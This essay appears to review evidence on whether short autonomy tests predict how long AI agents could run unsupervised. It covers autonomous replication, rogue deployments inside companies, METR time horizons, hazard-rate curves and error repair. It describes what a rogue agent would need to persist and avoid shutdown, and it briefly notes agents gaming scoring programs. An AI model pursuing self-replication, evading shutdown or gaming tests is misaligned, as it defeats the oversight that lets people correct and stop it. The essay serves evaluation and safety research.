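# What short autonomy tests can show about AI agents that run for months

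## What do autonomy tests measure, and what do months add?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools by a program, called a scaffold, so that it can take many actions in a row towards a goal. The scaffold gives the model information, runs its actions and stores its notes. Since 2023, researchers have been testing whether agents could pay for their own computers, copy themselves and keep running without human help. An agent that did this without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for it would be a rogue agent. Developers need to know roughly how close their models are to being able to do this when they decide how tightly to guard and monitor them.

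Autonomy tests usually last hours, and when one ends, the evaluators erase whatever the agent has built up. A rogue agent wouldn't be reset this way. It could run for months, keep notes, rewrite its own software and try again after each failure. It would also have months in which to run out of money, break its own programs or get caught. A short test may therefore make an agent look weaker or stronger than it would prove over a longer period, and it takes some work to tell which.

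### Agents, scaffolds and episodes

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, built agents that run in a simple loop. A program called the scaffold sends the model a text that states the goal and lists the available actions. The model may write out some reasoning, then chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. The scaffold carries out the action on a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one), adds the action and its result to the text, and sends the updated text back to the model for the next step.

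The model itself retains very little. It has access to what happened three steps ago only because the scaffold shows it a record, and that record cannot grow for ever, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window. When the simplest of the 2023 agents ran past the limit, its scaffold dropped the earliest actions. That may do no harm in a short job. Over months, nearly everything the agent had learned would depend on its persistent state, meaning the notes, files, accounts, programs and changed weights that carry over between sessions. (A model's weights are the numbers that training sets and that determine its behaviour.)

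An episode is one test run with a fixed start and end, after which the agent's state disappears. In the 2023 study, an episode ended when the agent gave its answer or was plainly stuck, for instance in a repetitive loop. METR (formerly ARC Evals), the non-profit that ran the study, has since greatly scaled up this testing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it now runs each task six times, and limits each run's time and how much text the model may process. The runs are independent, so the agent can't learn from its mistakes in earlier runs.

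### The first evaluation of autonomous replication

Kinniment and her co-authors gave the field its name for the thing it was looking for: autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. An AI system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following without human help:

- make money;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its own weights and scaffold on new machines, and improve itself;
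- recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

The threshold deliberately does not require the system to steal its own weights or break out of a developer's control, so that it would still be useful if somebody else had already leaked or stolen the weights. In that case, the hard part of an escape would be over before the agent did anything.

They then built four agents from two versions of GPT-4 and one of Anthropic's Claude, and gave each agent 12 tasks. The easiest amounted to finding a piece of information on a computer, and the authors judged the hardest to be close to ARA in difficulty. Human overseers checked any action that would interact with the outside world and sometimes simulated its result. They also overrode the models' refusals, because the tests were meant to measure the agents' abilities regardless of their willingness.

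The agents solved only the easiest of the twelve tasks. They often made sensible plans and completed many individual steps, but failed to overcome difficulties along the way. The authors had chosen tasks they thought were easier than ARA, so any agent capable of ARA should have passed most or all of them. The authors could therefore conclude fairly firmly that these agents were far from ARA.

That inference covers only the four agents as built. Kinniment and colleagues warned that a better scaffold, or further training of the same model, could produce a much more capable agent. They also did not think their results gave good assurance about the next generation of models, by which they meant roughly a hundredfold increase in effective computing power, unless developers ran further tests partway through training. Each agent tried each of the 12 tasks only once, for 48 runs in all, with the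 models' random variation minimized so that others could reproduce the results. The study therefore did not measure what repeated attempts would have achieved.

The authors worried more about what a system could do once it was able to replicate and had "years of runtime and thousands or millions of copies". The copies might spend their income on multiplying, running faster, training themselves further, writing better scaffolds or even training more advanced successors. None of the 12 tasks measured any of this over time, and tasks of that size probably could not have.

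### Wijk's threshold and a year of ordinary change

In the same year, Hjalmar Wijk, one of the co-authors, proposed a rough threshold for where serious danger would begin, which he presented as his own sketch and not the organisation's position. In his scenario, someone sets up an agent in an unmonitored data centre with a machine to work on, internet access, a copy of its own weights and scaffold, and a modest sum of money. The agent meets the threshold if it can earn more than it spends, use the surplus to set up copies of itself with roughly the same starting resources, and become plausibly resilient to people who want to stop it.

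What he would have liked to know was whether such a system would, in practice, avoid being shut down or pile up billions of dollars. He did not think that anyone could test this directly in a laboratory. Some steps cost too much or take too long to play out for real; his own example is ordering an item and waiting for it to arrive. Others would involve crimes, or harm to people who never agreed to take part. He therefore simplified the problem with four assumptions:

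- The agent has to go only from one copy to a few, and evaluators assume that it could repeat this at scale.
- Its resilience to opposition has to be plausible. Nobody has to demonstrate it against a real opponent.
- The world may change around the agent, but by no more than "reasonable distributional shifts".
- Where a real test would be unsafe or impractical, evaluators assume that circumstances favour the agent.

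All four make the threshold easier to reach than real survival. Wijk intended this, because he preferred a false alarm to a missed danger. Even in this easier form, he expected the test to be expensive and full of judgement calls, so he suggested that developers use sets of smaller, well-specified tasks as a stand-in and investigate further whenever a model did worryingly well. An agent that completed all his basic tasks would still not have shown it could do ARA, because those tasks didn't require it to earn money or adapt to obstacles. He also sketched tasks that would show an agent had passed the threshold, but he thought them impractical to run because it is very hard to find a contained task that includes all the complications of the real world.

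The third assumption bears most directly on time. It concerns distributional shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained for and the conditions it meets in use. Wijk gives everyday examples: a website the agent relied on closes, a competitor's similar product makes the agent's own unprofitable, a few large banks make their identity checks a little stricter, or the scaffold turns out to have an odd bug. As a rough guide, he took the changes one might expect over a year, so that an agent trained on data from 2023 should still cope in 2024, or changes that would cost society meaningfully less than $1 billion to make and adjust to. He did not require an agent to handle more than a few at once, or to survive a drastic change such as a new internet protocol that ensured a real human was behind all online activity.

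During a six-hour test, the conditions an agent works under barely change unless the evaluators change them. Prices stay the same, and a website that worked at the first step still works at the last. An agent can therefore pass with a method that would have stopped working by the following month. The evaluators learn that the agent can set something up, but very little about whether it could keep it running.

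Failing a short test also doesn't show that an agent would fail with more time. One of Wijk's basic tasks was to repair a faulty software installation, and he thought it would be very surprising for an ARA-capable system to fail at it, "especially given a lot of time to try out different approaches". An agent that gets stuck on the installation for an afternoon might still repair it within a month. Over a longer run, changes might break the agent, but it would also have time to recover from them.

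### Three clocks

Discussions of long-running agents often go wrong because a phrase such as "a 16-hour task" can mean any of three amounts of time. The first is the time a skilled person would need for the work. The second is running time, the clock time the agent spends operating. The third is calendar time, the days or months over which the agent has to persist, including any time it spends only waiting.

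An agent's time horizon, METR's best-known measure, is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. To find it, METR pays experts to do its tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the agent on the same tasks, fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time, and reads off the point where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, and METR says explicitly that it is not the length of time that agents can act autonomously.

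An agent with a 16-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that would take an expert 16 hours. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions and look fewer things up. If this agent worked four times as fast as the expert (a figure chosen only for illustration), a successful run would take four hours. A 16-hour horizon doesn't stop the agent from running for more than 16 hours, but it doesn't show that the agent could do so either.

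Calendar time is another separate quantity. METR estimates that the thousand or so runs in a full evaluation should in theory take about one day, though broken infrastructure usually makes them take longer. The evaluators therefore collect a lot of agent work while the world hardly changes. Running more copies in parallel would give them more attempts per day, but it would not show what prices will be next spring or whether an account opened today will still work then.

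Under METR's definition of a task, an agent that has to survive for a 30-day month does not necessarily face a 720-hour task. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task. Its typical long task is more like repairing a complicated system in which each fix reveals a new problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers the earlier fixes. Much of a rogue agent's month might be repetitive, such as paying the same bill and restarting the same program, and an agent with a one-hour time horizon could get through a lot of that. But it might then run into a complicated fault that it was far from able to fix, and its survival would depend on whether it could work around the fault or keep running despite it.

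The test tasks also may not closely resemble what an agent would have to do to survive. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin thinks they resemble real work of any kind too weakly for us to learn much from the graph. He quotes METR's own list of differences: a computer program can score every task, no other agents take part, few tasks require economy with a limited resource, and very few are punishing. His conclusion seems too harsh, since the same tasks do show a large change in something across successive models. But the differences he quotes matter for survival, because a rogue agent would have a limited budget and people trying to stop it, and some of its mistakes would be final.

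METR has since extended the measure. Until the autumn of 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable because its suite had too few tasks that long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, presented METR's new evidence in November and described capabilities relevant to AI R&D as getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, adds that the new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models remain weaker where the work calls for judgement. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives a second-hand figure of about one week of human working time for the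 newest horizons.

### What evaluators have found since

AI agents have become much better at the component skills of self-replication since 2023. The clearest series of results comes from RepliBench, a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. RepliBench splits self-replication into obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy there, and keeping the copy running. In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the 20 evaluations. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

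UK AISI ran these tests in closed environments, often with simulated versions of outside services. It considered the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete several of the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. AISI interprets the benchmark by the same logic as the 2023 study. A model that cannot do the component tasks probably cannot replicate, though being able to do all of them may not be enough.

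The scores for each stage are more informative than the average. The leading models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing copies and maintaining lasting access. A short test is least useful for measuring persistence, because in a few hours an evaluator can check whether the agent has arranged for its program to keep running but can only guess how long the arrangement would last.

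The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* describes a newer experiment by the research group Palisade, in which agents replicated themselves in 81% of attempts, up from 6% a year earlier. The test machines were weakly defended, and the researchers had picked them out for the agents. The result is evidence that agents can copy themselves in a laboratory, but it doesn't show what happens to the copies over the following months.

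Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies by how well their tests measured what they claimed to measure and how far the results would carry over to real use. The two studies they found on autonomous replication pointed in opposite directions, and they rated that evidence "speculative", a grade that describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely the danger is. Their review covers systems only up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the newest models. Their more lasting point, which is close to Wijk's, is that responsible researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities, so the absence of such a test doesn't show that the ability is absent.

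METR took a different approach in early 2026 and studied agents already working inside AI companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of unpublished information. METR asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start what it calls a rogue deployment, a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) specifies that the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or made one that would withstand a high-priority effort to shut it down.

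The finding concerns a different situation from Wijk's. An agent inside a company does not have to support itself financially, and it operates close to the people best placed to stop it. The companies also had some influence over what METR could publish. Each could redact its own unpublished information, and could have withdrawn from the exercise without a public announcement. METR says it still stands by its conclusions. They rest on a broad judgement from many kinds of evidence, since nobody tested a rogue deployment by letting it run for three months. They describe February and March 2026, and METR expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the following months.

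### What months add

Agents are better at starting than at keeping going, according to both AISI's scores and METR's judgement. Tests cover this ability to keep going least, although a few researchers have let agents run for a simulated year or for real weeks. Four things change when an agent runs for months instead of hours.

An agent that runs for months has more chances to fail than one in a short test. Some failures are recoverable errors, which the agent can notice and undo with some loss of time or money. Others are terminal: the agent loses access to its machines, its money runs out or somebody shuts it down. Survival depends on the hazard rate, the chance of a terminal failure in the next hour or day given that none has happened yet. A short test with no terminal failure is weak evidence about a danger that arises once a quarter.

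An agent that runs for months also gets more attempts than the agents of 2023, which had one try at each task. It could return to the same obstacle many times, as long as no single failure ended its run, so a step that works one time in twenty might be good enough.

A rogue agent that runs for months can store experience between attempts. In a test, the reset at the end of an episode deletes every note about what went wrong and every tool the agent has made for itself. A rogue agent would keep these, along with any false conclusions it had written down.

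An agent can also modify itself by changing its instructions, its scaffold or, if it holds them, its weights. The definition of ARA has included this kind of self-improvement from the start, but a test of a few hours leaves little time for a change to help or do damage.

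## How quickly does the chance of success fall as work gets longer?

If an agent gets each step of a job right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and one wrong step ruins the job, then it finishes an n-step job with probability p^n. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right finishes a 100-step job 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step job about once in 23,000 attempts. If it gets 99.9% of its steps right, it finishes the 1,000-step job 37% of the time. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten lets the agent do jobs ten times as long with the same reliability.

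The basic argument for expecting agents to fail over months is that even a very reliable agent eventually takes enough steps to go wrong. But real steps differ in difficulty, and an agent can sometimes notice a mistake and undo it, so how fast success falls in practice has to be measured. Most of the evidence comes from METR's time-horizon tests.

### A half-life for agents

Counting steps is awkward because people can divide the same task into different numbers of steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) instead measured a task's length by the minutes it would take a person. He proposed that an agent has roughly the same chance of failing for each of those minutes.

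Write S(t) for the probability that an agent completes a task that takes a skilled person t minutes. If the agent gets through any one minute's worth of work with probability c, it gets through t minutes' worth with probability c^t, just as with the steps. The 50% time horizon, T50, is the task length at which this probability is one half. Setting c^T50 = 1/2 gives c = 2^(−1/T50), and therefore

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

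Radioactive atoms decay according to the same formula, and T50 is the agent's half-life. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of human working time, and it is constant under this formula. An agent with a 16-hour horizon has a hazard rate of about 4.3% per hour, whether it is starting the task or has already done a hundred hours' worth of it.

The chance of completing a task doesn't depend on how one divides it up. Ord's example is an hour-long task, which has the same chance of success whether one describes it as six ten-minute tasks or as one twenty-minute task and forty one-minute tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is why an agent that can do a day's work can't be relied on to do two days' work just by continuing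 for another day.

Ord drew this curve over METR's results for six agents and judged, without a formal statistical comparison, that it fitted about as well as METR's own curve, which has two adjustable numbers instead of one. One check used results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model. METR estimated that it succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks and 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks, so the ratio of the shorter length to the longer was about 0.25. With a constant hazard rate, the ratio should be 0.32, which is close enough given how noisy the estimates were.

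The human results fitted a constant hazard rate less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, they should have succeeded on only about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord thought people might be better at repairing earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that the human curve pooled people of different abilities, which could produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant hazard rate.

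### Hamilton's falling hazard rate

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's results with the Weibull distribution, a standard curve from survival analysis (the branch of statistics that studies how long people live and how long machines last). The Weibull adds one number, k, to Ord's formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

If k is 1, the formula is the same as Ord's. If k is above 1, the hazard rate rises as the task goes on, as it does for a part that wears out. If k is below 1, it falls. With k = 0.6, for instance, the hazard rate 100 hours into a task is about 40% of the rate at 10 hours.

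Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model he tested. It was roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord changed his mind in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a more flexible curve always fits at least as well as a simpler one.

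Ord puts the typical value of k for AI models at about 0.6 and says it has barely changed over the years. Newer models have done better because their hazard rate has fallen as much at the start of a task as later on. He had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to be an exception because its 50% horizon was long but its 80% horizon was only average, a pattern that a value of k closer to that of humans would produce. But the fit gave it a k typical of AI models. Ord found this puzzling and suggested that the data for any one model might be too noisy.

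METR's own curve comes from a different tradition, the statistics of exams. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give it as

log(S/(1 − S)) = α − β log2(t)

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The number α reflects how capable the agent is, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. With β = 0.6, each doubling cuts the odds of success by about 45%. METR fits α and β separately for each agent. A slope of 0.6 implies a hazard rate that also falls throughout the task, although the curve isn't built from a hazard rate.

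### What the curves imply beyond the horizon

The curves give similar success rates for tasks about as long as the horizon, but the rates differ greatly for tasks far from that length. The table gives each curve's success rate for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| Human time for the task | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Logistic, slope 0.6 | Weibull, k = 0.37 (human value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
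| 1.6 hours | 93% | 84% | 88% | 74% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 25% | 35% | 35% | 41% |
| 160 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 12% | 20% |
| 1,600 hours | practically 0 | 0.002% | 2% | 2% |

A 160-hour task is about a month of full-time work for a person. The agent would complete about one such task in a thousand under a constant hazard rate, about one in eight under the logistic curve, and about one in five with the human value of k. Someone deciding how closely to guard the agent might well treat these as different situations.

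At 32 hours, the Weibull with k = 0.6 and the logistic curve predict the same chance of success to the nearest percentage point. The longest tasks in the METR suite that Nguyen and Fithian analysed took about 30 hours, so for an agent like this one, the two curves hardly differ at any length above the horizon where METR has data. At 1,600 hours, their predictions differ by a factor of about a thousand. Ord reports that the logistic curve fitted slightly better overall in Hamilton's comparison. He still slightly prefers the Weibull because he found it more plausible before looking at the data, but he accepts that nobody knows which is right.

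The slope of 0.6 is only approximate. A model's slope can be calculated from its 50% and 80% horizons, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both as they stood in METR's data file in October 2026. GPT-5.2's horizons of about 5.9 hours and 66 minutes give a slope of 0.57. Claude Opus 4.6's horizons of about 12 hours and 70 minutes give 0.41. At ten times its 50% horizon, that shallower slope would give Claude Opus 4.6 a success rate of 20%, compared with 12% for a slope of 0.6. The difference in slope may well be noise, because Nguyen and Fithian found that a single slope shared by all the AI models nearly always predicted results on unseen tasks better than separate slopes did.

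How much the curves disagree depends on the ratio of task length to horizon, so the disagreement shifts to longer tasks as models improve. If the newest models have a horizon of about a working week, as the second-hand figure mentioned earlier suggests, a 160-hour task is only four times the horizon. A constant hazard rate would then give a 6% chance of success, the Weibull with k = 0.6 would give 20%, and the logistic curve would give 23%.

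The curves also disagree about how reliably agents do short tasks. According to Ord, the longest task an agent could complete 99% of the time is one-twentieth as long on the Weibull curve as on the logistic curve. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. Yet this number is important for an agent running for months. If the agent has one small chore a day that must go right, it has about a 40% chance of getting through 90 days without a slip at 99% reliability, and a 91% chance at 99.9%.

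### Do agents become more reliable as they go?

A falling hazard rate does not necessarily mean that an agent becomes more reliable as it works. An agent might make most of its mistakes while finding its way around the task, and fewer once it has a working approach. If so, the agents that got through their first weeks would be the ones to worry about, because waiting for them to fail would be less and less likely to stop them.

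The data alone can't support that reading. As Nguyen and Fithian describe them, METR's data list the agent, the task, the time the task takes a person, and whether the agent succeeded for each run. The curves compare success on short tasks with success on different, longer tasks, so they don't show whether a failed 10-hour run went wrong in the first hour or the last.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks is enough to produce a falling hazard rate. Ord had already described this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 essay. Suppose that at every length, half of all tasks are hard and half are easy, and that the agent's half-life is 4 hours on the hard tasks and 64 hours on the easy ones. The hazard rate is constant on every task, so the agent never becomes less likely to fail in the next hour as it works through one.

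At 16 hours, the agent completes 6% of the hard tasks and 84% of the easy ones, or 45% overall. At 160 hours, it completes almost none of the hard tasks and 18% of the easy ones, or 9% overall. An analyst who saw only the totals would find a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. If the hazard rate were constant, the success rate at 160 hours would then be about 0.01%. Since it is 9%, the analyst would conclude that the hazard rate must fall as tasks go on. A Weibull curve drawn through the points at 12 and 160 hours would have a k of about 0.5, even further below 1 than Ord's typical value for AI models.

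There is good evidence that METR's tasks are a mixture of this sort. METR reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all these tasks had shared one constant hazard rate, GPT-5 would have had between a 40% and a 63% chance of success on each run. Over METR's usual six runs, it would then have got the same result every time on no more than about 7% of the tasks, rather than the roughly two thirds that METR observed.

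Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI models and 228 tasks. If task length alone determined an agent's chance of success and the runs were independent, all of an agent's runs on a task should have had the same outcome about 60% of the time. They had the same outcome 83% of the time. An agent's success evidently depends a lot on the particular task, and task length captures only part of the difference between tasks.

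They also found that difficulty does not rise smoothly with length. Tasks that take a person 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI models, while outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily. It is much more likely that METR's 30-minute tasks happen to be about as hard as its 2-minute ones than that an agent working through a long task has little trouble from minute 2 to minute 30 and then starts to struggle again, as the curve would imply if it tracked one agent at work.

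Agents could also be becoming steadier as they work, but the mixture of tasks would hide how much each effect contributes. The human value of k is even harder to interpret, because it mixes different people as well as different tasks. That may account for some of the gap between humans and AI models.

The two explanations have different consequences for an agent that runs for months. Suppose an agent has worked on a project for a hundred hours without failing, and then has to start on something unfamiliar. If agents become steadier with time, and this carries over to new work, its hazard rate on the new task should be low. If the hazard rate was low only because the project was easy, the chance that the new task is one it can't do is the same as it was before those hundred hours. The ordinary changes that Wijk described would keep giving a rogue agent unfamiliar tasks, so under the second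 explanation its hundred good hours would be weak evidence that it could keep going.

### How little data there is on long tasks

The suite that METR used for most of 2026 had few long tasks. METR (2026) counted 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of those 31, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29% of tasks in the whole suite have an expert's figure instead of a usable measurement, so the problem is much worse among the long tasks than among the short ones. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, makes the same point in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and doesn't take the specific number for the latest models literally.

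A shortage of hard tasks also makes it difficult to put an upper limit on a strong model's horizon. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't, to place the model between them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

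That uncertainty matters about as much as the choice of curve. Even if we use only the Weibull curve with k = 0.6, the estimated success rate of Opus 4.6 on a 160-hour task, or a month's work, varies about sixtyfold. It would succeed about 0.5% of the time if its horizon were at the bottom of the interval and 31% of the time if its horizon were at the top.

METR also has to decide what counts as success. Agents sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. METR searches for such runs with software and by hand, and several people review the suspicious ones before it settles the scores. When a suite has only a few tasks near the top of a model's range, a handful of these decisions could change the model's horizon substantially.

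The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. Progress since 2023 also looked faster, with the horizon doubling every 131 days on the new suite, compared with 165 days on the old one. METR's original estimate of the doubling time, for the longer period since 2019, was about seven months.

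Even at the slowest of these rates, growth in the horizon would soon matter more than which curve is right. A horizon that doubles every 131 days grows tenfold in about 14 months, and one that doubles every seven months does so in just under two years. A 160-hour task that one model had almost no chance of completing under Ord's original formula would be a 50% chance for a successor one or two years later. Cotra's experience is a reason not to rely on the slower trend. In January 2026 her median guess for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, but by early March she had concluded from the estimate for Opus 4.6 that her forecasts were much too conservative.

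Newsroom America reported that METR added longer tasks in November 2026. These should help with the shortage and let METR compare the curves where they differ, provided it knows how long the tasks take experts. Measuring that is hard, because timing several experts on a month-long task takes several months of expert work. Nguyen and Fithian add that there is no reason to expect difficulty to keep rising with length as it has so far. Beyond 30 hours it might level off, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or rise steeply.

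### Success rates on real research work

OpenAI's internal figures offer a rough check on the test results. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete the company's researchers' tasks without help. In October 2026, the rate was 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. In March, the rates were 23% and 13%.

The second group of tasks is about twice as long as the first, so under Ord's original rule its success rate should be the square of the first group's. Squaring 46% gives 21%, well below OpenAI's estimate of 35%. Squaring the March figure of 23% gives 5%, compared with an estimate of 13%. Both pairs imply a k of a little under 0.5. Success on this work therefore falls more slowly than it would under a constant hazard rate, as it does on METR's tasks. OpenAI estimated both the task lengths and the success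 rates, so the exact value of k means little.

In OpenAI's figures, too, success varied with the kind of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a training run, 35% at launching one, and 25% at writing code for the software that runs finished models. A rogue agent would probably need to do some of each, because it would have to monitor its programs and keep its own model running. An average over all three would not show which one it was most likely to fail at.

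The difference in level is more striking. A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, but METR's tests had for months been giving leading models horizons of 12 hours or more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, says this gap proves that METR's chart is badly misleading about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. Like Witkin, it argues that tasks a computer can score are tidier than real work. It also finds that the length of task that agents at OpenAI complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

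The essay is right that nobody should apply a horizon from METR's tests to other work, and METR doesn't recommend it either. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, and has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it. But a lower horizon on messier work doesn't make the original measurement wrong, and OpenAI's figures show success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubling in seven months. For a rogue agent, the safest assumption is probably that its horizon would be well below the one measured on METR's suite and would rise quickly from one generation of models to the next.

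### A failed task and a stopped agent

In survival analysis, S(t) is usually the chance that a patient is still alive or a machine still working at time t. Ord and Hamilton use the same mathematics, but in their data a "failure" means only that the agent didn't complete the task. It may have submitted a wrong answer or used up its allowance of text. Most of these agents could have carried on with something else if the evaluators hadn't ended the run.

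An agent with a 6% success rate on 160-hour tasks could therefore have a higher or lower chance than 6% of still running after 160 hours. A rogue agent whose business failed after a month would lose the time and money it had spent, but it might still have its machines and enough money to start again. An agent that did all its work perfectly could still stop on the third day because somebody noticed it and turned it off. Predicting how long an agent would last requires the hazard rate for terminal failures alone, per day of calendar time, which METR's tests do not measure.

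## Do agents repair their mistakes or build on them?

An agent that runs for a month will make many mistakes, but most of them don't have to stop it. It can replace a program if it installs the wrong version, for example, but it can't recover its own weights if it deletes the only copy. How long the agent lasts depends on how often it makes serious mistakes and how many of them it repairs before they end the run.

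### How much the share repaired matters

Suppose an agent makes one serious error every 16 hours of running time on average, repairs a share r of these errors, and stops for good at the first one it fails to repair. Its chance of still running after T hours is then

S(T) = e^(−(1 − r)T/16)

where e is about 2.718. The 16 hours is an invented figure for the time between errors and has nothing to do with METR's time horizons. Thirty days is 720 hours, so the agent makes 45 serious errors in that time on average.

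| Share of errors repaired | Expected unrepaired errors in 30 days | Chance of lasting 30 days | Chance of lasting 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.5 | 1% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 0.45 | 64% | 26% |
| 99.9% | 0.045 | 96% | 87% |

An agent that repairs nine out of ten errors will almost certainly stop within the month. Raising the repair rate from 90% to 99% helps exactly as much as making serious errors ten times rarer, because either change cuts the number of unrepaired errors by a factor of ten.

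The formula assumes that errors arrive at a constant rate, are independent of each other, and are always fatal if unrepaired. Probably none of these assumptions is exactly true. If the unrepaired errors came in bunches of three, the agent that repairs 90% of its errors would face 1.5 bunches a month instead of 4.5 separate errors, and its chance of lasting 30 days would be 22% instead of 1%. If each error made further errors more likely, the total number of errors would grow and the chance of lasting 30 days would fall. The table shows how sensitive survival is to repair, but it isn't a forecast.

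Errors also tend to take time to do damage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model in which an agent is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean agent has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated agent has a 5% chance of failing. An agent that never repairs contamination has about a 10% chance of surviving 100 steps. That rises to about 60% if a contaminated agent has a 25% chance of repair at each step.

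In this model, with repair at 25% against 5%, the agent repairs a mistake in time five times out of six. But an agent that doesn't know anything is wrong is very unlikely to start a repair, however good it is at making them.

### Do past errors cause new ones?

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether errors are independent, using a task so simple that bad planning or missing knowledge couldn't explain a failure. The model received a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, it received one of the words and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

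The first tests used open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right nearly every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. Larger models completed many more turns than smaller ones before making a mistake, although the task needed no extra knowledge.

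The models also got worse as they went along. The cause could have been the growing length of the text or the models' own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the record had no wrong answers, accuracy was still below its starting level, so length caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

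Making the models bigger fixed only the problem with length. Models with more than 200 billion weights, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, but they still did worse as the researchers added errors to it. The researchers suggest this happens because language models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a record full of wrong answers makes another wrong answer more likely.

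Reasoning before answering removed the effect in the Qwen3 models trained to do it. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, which may be why. Prompting models without that training to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

The other fixes had mixed results. Telling models to recheck the total in each turn helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing, and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the recheck. A majority vote among several answers helped only slightly. Showing the model only the last few turns worked well, but only because a running total makes the earlier turns unnecessary. An agent that has to remember why it set up a server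 the way it did can't drop its history as safely.

Much of this is now out of date. The steep early decline applies to models that answer without reasoning, whereas today's leading agents usually reason before they act. The paper's ranking of reasoning models is also dated, because GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet both now have successors. The ranking compares the longest list of words each model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, which was 2,176 words for GPT-5 and 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

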